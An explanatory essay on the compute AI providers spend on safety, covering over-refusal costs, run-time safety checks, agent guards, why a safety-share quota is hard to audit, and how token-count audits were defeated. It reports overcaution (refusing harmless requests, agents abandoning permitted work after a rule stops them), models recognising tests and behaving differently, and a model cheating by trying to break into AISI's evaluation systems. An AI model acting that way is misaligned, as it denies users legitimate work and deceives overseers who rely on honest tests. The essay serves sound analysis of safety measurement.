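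Training the 7-billion-parameter R1-ALT on 3,000 examples instead of 1,000 cut its refusals of XSTest questions from 31.6% to 2.4%, and it also complied with somewhat fewer harmful requests. When In and colleagues instead kept the total at 1,000 and raised the number of harmless examples from 100 to 500, over-refusal fell to 2%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 14% to 73%.

These rates come from questions that researchers chose because they look dangerous. If such requests make up a fraction x of someone's work, and the model refuses a fraction r of them, the model refuses about

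x × r

of that person's requests by mistake. Take r = 31.6%. A security team for which half of all requests look dangerous would lose about 16% of them. A business translating furniture catalogues, where perhaps one request in 1,000 looks dangerous, would lose 0.03%. This is why over-refusal can be a serious cost for some users even when a provider's overall refusal rate is tiny, like the 0.05% for Anthropic's latest published classifiers.

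More reasoning at run time doesn't reliably stop models from refusing harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on explicit refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Those trained only on the reasons answered many more harmless requests. Telling the models to "think step by step" before answering made only small, inconsistent differences, so the training data mattered more.

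### Checks added while the model runs

In *Reasoning Guard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add safety deliberation at run time without changing the model's weights. Their method, ReasoningGuard, tracks attention, the internal scores that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. When later tokens draw unusually heavily on one token, it tends to mark the point where the model stops restating the request and starts working on it. ReasoningGuard inserts a short passage there, beginning with "Wait", that reminds the model to be responsible and prompts it to consider whether it should answer. The method then generates ten short continuations and keeps the one that draws most on the inserted passage.

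The method Wang and colleagues tested raised generation time by about 5% on one small DeepSeek model and 9% on another. The share of harmful final answers, averaged over several tests, fell from 46.4% to 4.6% on the first model and from 41.8% to 5.7% on the second. They measured time per token on harmful requests, so the delay on a long harmless task could be different.

The method also reduced accuracy somewhat, even though it involved no training. Average scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics fell from 71.6% to 67.5% in one case and from 70.2% to 68.1% in the other. Unlike a loss from training, this one would disappear if somebody switched the check off, for example on work that can't hurt anyone.

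A safety measure that adds little delay can still noticeably reduce accuracy. A plain safety reminder in the prompt added 1% or less to the generation time but lowered accuracy by about seven points on both models. SmoothLLM, an older defence that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt, took 35% to 37% longer and cut average accuracy to 43.2% and 35.2% on the two models.

The passage's position matters as much as its length. Wang and colleagues tried three positions on one of the models. The scores for harmless requests range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the model answers and refuses the right ones.

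| Position of the passage | Harmful requests fulfilled | Score on requests that look dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 24% | 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 45% | 0.84 |
| Where attention marks a change | 16% | 0.81 |

The inserted passage is the same length in all three cases, so a rule that set only the number of safety tokens would not distinguish the best from the worst.

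### When safety reasoning displaces the task

If a provider raises the model's token limit to make room for a safety check, the user waits longer and pays more. Otherwise, the check leaves the model fewer tokens for reasoning about the task.

*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of tighter limits on reasoning. It tested small models trained to reason for a requested length, using lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Scores on science and law school admission questions rose steadily with length, while scores on AIME problems levelled off after 2,048 tokens. After further safety training, the models also resisted more jailbreaks when they reasoned for longer, though the test had only 60 prompts.

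Latif and colleagues got the opposite result when they switched thinking on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. The share of unsafe answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with thinking on. Balaji and colleagues had trained their models on safety examples of many lengths, which may be why longer reasoning helped those models.

Each prompt in Balaji and colleagues' tests was either a problem to solve or an attack to resist, so the two kinds of reasoning never competed for tokens. An invented example shows what happens when they do. Suppose a model's accuracy after T tokens of task reasoning is

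A(T) = 80% × (1 − exp(−T / 1,000))

The curve rises quickly and then levels off, roughly as the AIME scores did. If the cap on all reasoning is B tokens and safety takes S of them, the loss is

A(B) − A(B − S)

The table compares a fixed 300 tokens of safety deliberation with a safety overhead of 20%, which takes a sixth of the budget.

| Cap in tokens | Accuracy with no safety deliberation | Points lost to 300 safety tokens | Points lost at 20% overhead |
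|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31.5% | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 50.6% | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 69.2% | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 4,000 | 78.5% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 8,000 | 80.0% | Less than 0.1 | Less than 0.1 |

If a safety check uses a small number of tokens, S, the loss is about S times the slope of the curve at the cap. At a cap of 8,000 tokens the curve is flat, so the check displaces reasoning that would have added almost nothing. At a cap of 1,000 tokens, the last hundred tokens of reasoning still add about three points, so a 100-token check lowers the score by about that much.

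An overhead rule limits that damage on short tasks, but only by shortening the check. At a cap of 500 tokens, it leaves 83 for safety, which may be too few for the model to finish the check. On long tasks, it sets aside more tokens than the check needs.

Safety checks that take some reasoning away from the task might even help if the model already reasons for too long. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that a small Nvidia model's longest attempts at AIME problems were the least accurate. But models also write more when a problem is hard, so this doesn't show that stopping earlier would have produced better answers.

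A provider can avoid the loss by raising the token cap, but answers then take longer. Balaji and colleagues' smallest model wrote about 42 tokens per second on AIME problems, so a 300-token check would add about seven seconds. Storing the model's weights less precisely raised its speed to 69 tokens per second, which would shorten the delay to just over four seconds. But that change lowered the models' safety scores by 3 to 7 points, and a cruder version cut safe responses at 512 tokens from 40% to 10%. A few seconds hardly matter for most written answers, though delays of this kind caused collisions in *RT-Safe*'s street simulator.

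### When a check improves the work

Some checks can make the work better, because an action that damages a file or deletes the wrong record also fails the task. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested such checks using ordinary software, without a language model. Before an agent runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the software checks that the program exists, the syntax is valid and the program accepts the chosen options. This caught 95.8% of invalid commands, wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones, and typically took 2.55 milliseconds.

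The benefit is greatest for errors that produce no warning. Some agents edit code by line number. If the file has shifted by one line since the agent read it, the edit goes in the wrong place. In Althoubi's tests, this silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. A tool that located each edit by the surrounding text, and made no edit when the match was uncertain, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

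Real agents would probably benefit less than these figures suggest. Althoubi made four-fifths of the test commands invalid on purpose. If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. The checks also test only whether an action will work as written, so a valid command to delete a database would pass. Because Althoubi tested single commands and edits, the results don't show how many more tasks an agent would complete.

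That depends heavily on what happens after a check blocks something. Suppose a serious error would ruin a fraction e of an agent's runs. A check catches a fraction d of those errors and wrongly blocks a fraction a of the sound runs. After a block, the agent finds another way to finish with probability r. The check then changes the share of tasks completed by

e × d × r − (1 − e) × a × (1 − r)

If every block ends the run, the agent never recovers (r = 0), and the check can only reduce the number of tasks completed. If the agent would fail 10% of tasks without the check (e), and the check blocks 90% of those failing runs (d) and 5% of the runs that would have succeeded (a), the completion rate falls by 4.5 percentage points. If the agent recovers from half of the blocks, the completion rate instead rises by about 2 points. The check breaks even when the agent recovers from one block in three.

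Existing systems differ in what happens after a guard blocks an action. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the run. It made agents safer but somewhat worse at completing tasks. In *OSGuard* (2026), the guard returns its reason for blocking the action, and the agent proposes another one from the same state.

In practice, agents still have trouble continuing with harmless work after a safety check stops them. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a coding agent with 15 rules learned from earlier mistakes. Reviewers found 129 runs in which the rules prevented something harmful, and in 100 of those the agent also finished all the harmless work. But it left harmless work undone in 55 runs altogether, often because it gave up after a rule stopped it. Even when the agent finished the same harmless work as before, that was not an improvement in the work.

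The most direct evidence that safety checks can improve an agent's work comes from ToolSafe, a system that checks each step before the agent takes it. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of research on agents, ToolSafe cut harmful tool calls by an average of 65% and helped agents complete more harmless tasks while attackers were planting instructions in what the agents read. An agent that follows planted instructions may abandon the user's task, so blocking them helps it finish. The result is only weak evidence about agents that nobody is attacking, because checks on those agents may raise false alarms more often than they prevent mistakes.

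## Could a required share be measured and enforced?

If a law required a minimum safety share, someone would have to count the compute that goes to safety. That is fairly easy for most external checks. A classifier, for example, is a separate program running on particular chips that the provider already has to budget for. A regulator learns less from this count when a check reuses work the model does anyway. Anthropic's probes, for instance, add almost no compute, however many attacks they catch.

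Safety deliberation is harder to count because the model mixes it with the rest of its reasoning.

### One trace, two honest audits

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free disk space by clearing old build files, which a computer generates when it turns source code into a program. Before deleting anything, the agent writes the seven sentences below, which total 100 tokens. Auditor A counts a sentence as safety only if the agent had no other reason to write it. Auditor B counts every sentence that helps prevent harm, even if the task also needed it.

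| Sentence | Tokens | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The disk is 95% full, and the build folder takes up 40 GB." | 18 | Task | Task |
| "I'll list the folder's contents before deleting anything." | 12 | Task | Safety |
| "The subfolder called release has files that changed this morning." | 12 | Task | Safety |
| "Someone may still be using those." | 8 | Safety | Safety |
| "The user asked me to clear old files, so release is outside the request." | 18 | Task | Safety |
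| "There is no backup, so I couldn't undo a mistake." | 12 | Safety | Safety |
| "I'll delete everything except release, then report how much space that freed." | 20 | Task | Task |

Auditor A reports a safety share of 20% and Auditor B reports 62%. If the law required 25%, A would find a breach and B would find more than twice the minimum. Both ways of counting are reasonable, because the agent has to list the folder to do its job, and listing it is also how it discovers the danger. Accountants have the same problem when one process yields two products, and they divide the shared cost by convention.

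Real traces are just as ambiguous. In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025) used a language model to label 52,473 sentences of reasoning about harmful requests. Each sentence could get up to three labels, and the model assigned 66,620 in total. Of these, 22% were for stating or flagging a risk. The share rises to 40% with labels for planning a safe response, and to 50% with those for interpreting the request and the user's motives as well. The safety share could therefore more than double depending on which categories the law counted.

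A sentence's label can also depend on what the model does next. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels the sentence "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as "Performative Safety" if it goes on to help. By the same logic, the sentence about the missing backup counts as a safety check only if the agent then spares the release folder. An auditor would have to look at the outcome to decide how much compute had gone to safety.

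Trained people agree on such labels fairly well but not perfectly. Kakkar and colleagues screened 12 candidate annotators and kept eight, split into two groups. Agreement was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), two annotators disagreed over whether a sentence about finding a midpoint was reasoning or planning, even though the material was mathematics and science. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5 sorted passages into eight kinds of reasoning and matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

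A regulator could make its measurement of the share repeatable by specifying one labelling model and one prompt. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model, when rerun on the same mathematics traces, gave more than 90% of tokens the same label as before. But a labelling model can make the same mistake every time, and providers who knew which one the regulator used could train their own models to write text that it would count as safety checks.

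### How to meet a quota without making anything safer

The easiest way to raise the measured share is to relabel existing reasoning as safety checks. Switching from Auditor A's rule to Auditor B's triples the share for the same trace. If the law counted only marked safety blocks, like those in MOSAIC, a provider could train its model to do its ordinary planning inside them.

A provider could also report tokens that its model never wrote. Researchers have studied this as a billing problem, because users pay for hidden reasoning that they can't count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) called it token inflation and urged independent audits. *CoIn* (2025) proposed an audit in which the provider splits the reasoning into blocks and gives the auditor digital fingerprints of them, which prevent later changes. The auditor then samples some blocks and checks whether their meaning fits the answer.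 This method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

A year later, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, got past that audit by submitting several copies of the real reasoning. A copied block fits the answer as well as the original, so the audit accepted an average increase of 1,469% in the token count. When identical blocks were rejected, they added a few stray tokens to each copy and still inflated the count by 687%. Against a different audit, in which the user could read all the reasoning, they overreported by 50.85%, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

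Under a quota, the motive would be to exaggerate safety compute instead of the bill. If a provider's true safety share is s and the law requires r, the provider has to multiply its safety count by

r(1 − s) / [s(1 − r)]

A provider would have to inflate its safety count by 375% to report a true 5% share as 20%. Reporting 15% as 20% would take only a 42% increase, which is less than Hoque and colleagues achieved with the reasoning visible, though this assumes their method would work on the safety part alone. They conclude that an honest count needs evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a record from secure hardware, a cryptographic proof, or a third party that runs the request again.

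None of that would stop padding, because the model really does generate the padded tokens. A provider could train its model to end every piece of reasoning with 200 tokens about the importance of safety. An auditor couldn't assume that this text had any effect, since a model's written reasoning often doesn't determine its decision.

External checks can be padded too. Suppose a provider's classifier adds 1% to its compute, and the law requires 20%. The provider could run the classifier 20 times on each request and get the same verdict every time. It could also replace the classifier with a much larger one that catches nothing more.

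Finally, a provider can raise the share by using less compute on the user's task. If it uses 10 units on safety and 90 on the task, the share is 10%. If it lowers the default effort level so that the task gets 40 units and safety still gets 10, the share rises to 20%. The provider has added no safety checks, and the answers probably get worse.

An auditor could detect padding by removing the extra text and checking whether the model's behavior changes, and could detect an oversized classifier by comparing its verdicts with those of a small one. Both methods test results, so the auditor might as well test results from the start instead of first measuring the share of compute.

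### Testing the results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by trying to break them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. The testers didn't need to know how much compute the safeguards used. They also found that every system could still be bypassed in some way, which they couldn't have learned from a compute figure.

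Providers could try to game these tests as well, for instance by running extra checks on accounts they know belong to testers. Testers can avoid this by using ordinary customer accounts. It is harder to stop the model itself from recognising a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results show that models can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

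Evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the others. Suppose the suspicion caused that difference, and the model suspects a fraction w of test cases but never suspects real ones. A test would then report an unsafe rate of

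39% − 15 × w percentage points

At w = 19%, the average for single-turn episodes across the models whose reasoning *SayDo* could read, the test result would be 36% instead of 39%. If the model suspected every test, the result would be 24%, and the regulator would miss more than a third of the unsafe behaviour.

But the suspicion may not cause the difference. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, then concluded that it was expected to pour, and poured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so barely changed open models' answers.

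A test can still be unusable if the model recognizes it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize it was being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

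Models also cheat. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating. In one hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

These are serious weaknesses, and tests for rare harms also need thousands of cases. But even a flawed test can show that a safeguard does nothing, which a count of tokens or chip-hours can't.

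### What the available tools could show an auditor

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern inference, of which six monitor it, seven verify what happened and seven restrict it. A four-point scale rates how ready each one is:

- currently deployable, if a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use
- near-term, if the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up
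- requires R&D, if key parts are missing and might take five to ten years
- speculative, if it exists only as an idea

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are in the top category, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative. The top category covers only the commercial technology, not whether a regulator could trust it. Nine of the mechanisms are relevant to safety spending.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What an auditor could learn | What would remain unknown |
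|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records for each request | Deployable | How many tokens the provider reports | Whether the report is true |
| Separate counts of reasoning tokens | Deployable | How much of the output was reasoning | How much of the reasoning concerned safety |
| Visible reasoning | Deployable | What the model wrote about safety | Whether it affected the decision |
| Signed records of tool calls | Deployable | Whether an agent called a guard before acting | Whether the guard's verdict was any good |
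| Output filters | Deployable | That a filter is in place and what it blocks | How much compute it uses |
| Reports of test results | Deployable | What the provider tested and what it found | Whether the report is honest and complete |
| Secure hardware that certifies what it runs | Near-term | That a particular classifier really ran | Whether running it was useful |
| Cryptographic proofs and certificates for each output | Requires R&D | Which model produced which answer | Why the model reasoned as it did |

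(The last row combines two mechanisms, the proofs and the certificates.)

Secure hardware looks the most useful for enforcing a quota on external checks. A secure chip isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what it is running, so a provider couldn't simply report classifier runs that never happened. Nvidia's chips and Google's cloud already support this, but none of the four services Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offers it to customers who call a model. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Cryptographic proofs could also verify the checks without revealing the model's weights, but producing one for a frontier model would take far too much time and compute.

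Visible reasoning is less consistently available than its rating suggests. OpenAI gives developers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic can return the reasoning, a summary of it or just a signature, depending on the model and the setting. Google shows reasoning in its console but sends programs an encrypted version. An auditor would need special access to label the sentences in a trace.

Output filters vary just as much. Amazon sells a configurable filter, Anthropic runs its own, Google lets developers set thresholds, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service that runs only when developers call it. A quota would have to specify whether a check counts towards the provider's share when the customer starts it.

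Ansari also rates each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles (the developer of a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it). Against a highly capable state-level deployer, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate, and the other three (secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits) offer only partial protection. They fall short because a state can run models on its own machines, where nobody else's meters or filters apply.

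Under a domestic quota, the more likely cheat is a company. Ansari rates only two mechanisms as adequate against a deployer of medium capability: secure hardware and signed tool calls. Signed calls would help to audit a business that builds on someone else's model, because the business can't forge the signatures, but they would help less against a provider that holds the signing keys. Auditing such a provider would therefore depend on secure hardware, which providers haven't yet built into their services.

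These ratings are one person's judgment. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two, but nobody rechecked the ratings of how well the mechanisms hold up against adversaries.

### Open weights, trade secrets and privacy

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, there is no provider to measure the compute spent on safety checks. The owner can leave out the external checks and retrain the model to skip its safety deliberation. A law could still bind companies that host such models for others, and Ansari notes that filters outside the model can keep working after the model is retrained if the host controls them. For models on private computers, Ansari sees no option except controls on the chips.

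Providers also have reasons to keep auditors out. Hoque and colleagues point out that competitors could train on exposed reasoning, attackers could use it to get around safeguards, and it may contain users' private information. Binding auditors to confidentiality would remove most of the competitive risk, though a leak would be damaging.

Users' privacy is a harder problem, because a trace is hard to understand without the user's request. Ansari compares inspecting individual requests to communications surveillance, and considers it unresolved whether laws such as Europe's data protection rules would allow such inspections. Some requests also won't be available to inspect. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can have it keep none.

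Sampling would limit the intrusion. If the safety share varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an auditor who wants the average to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, needs about

(1.96 × 20 / 1)² ≈ 1,540

requests, out of what may be billions. A share of all tokens would need a larger sample, because a few very long requests use much of the compute. Labelling is also cheap. Kakkar and colleagues paid $22.38 to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 1,018 traces, so 1,540 similar ones would cost about $34. A labelling program on secure hardware could go further and release only the totals, so that no person read the requests.

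But reading more requests wouldn't reduce the disagreement between Auditors A and B, who differed by 42 points on a trace that both had read in full.

### What providers could publish today

Caputo suggested in 2025 that regulators monitor inference compute along with other inputs to AI. Providers could publish several useful figures without waiting for a law or new hardware.

The simplest figure to report is each product's overhead from external checks, along with the numerator and denominator used to calculate it. The company-wide reports that Dean and Larsen propose wouldn't show whether a coding agent gets more checking than a chatbot.

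Providers could also publish the fraction of traffic that goes through each stage of checking and how much compute each stage uses. Without these figures, it is hard to tell why a provider's overhead fell. If the second stage accounts for nearly all of a 20% overhead, the overhead could drop to about 10% because engineers made that stage twice as efficient, or because the provider now sends it half as much traffic. The efficiency gain would be progress, but checking less traffic might reduce safety. Any breakdown by topic should go only to the regulator, because attackers could use it to find where the checks are thinnest.

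A single percentage for safety deliberation would be misleading. A provider could instead label a random sample under both a narrow and a broad rule, and publish both results and the rules.

The most useful disclosure would be safety results at every effort setting the provider sells. For each setting, it could give the average number of reasoning tokens, the rate of harmful responses, the rate of needless refusals and, for agents, how often they did damage. Fu and colleagues found in tests of gpt-oss-120b that safety can differ greatly between settings. A business choosing the low setting to save money ought to know how that affects safety, and the provider can find out by running its existing tests once at each setting.
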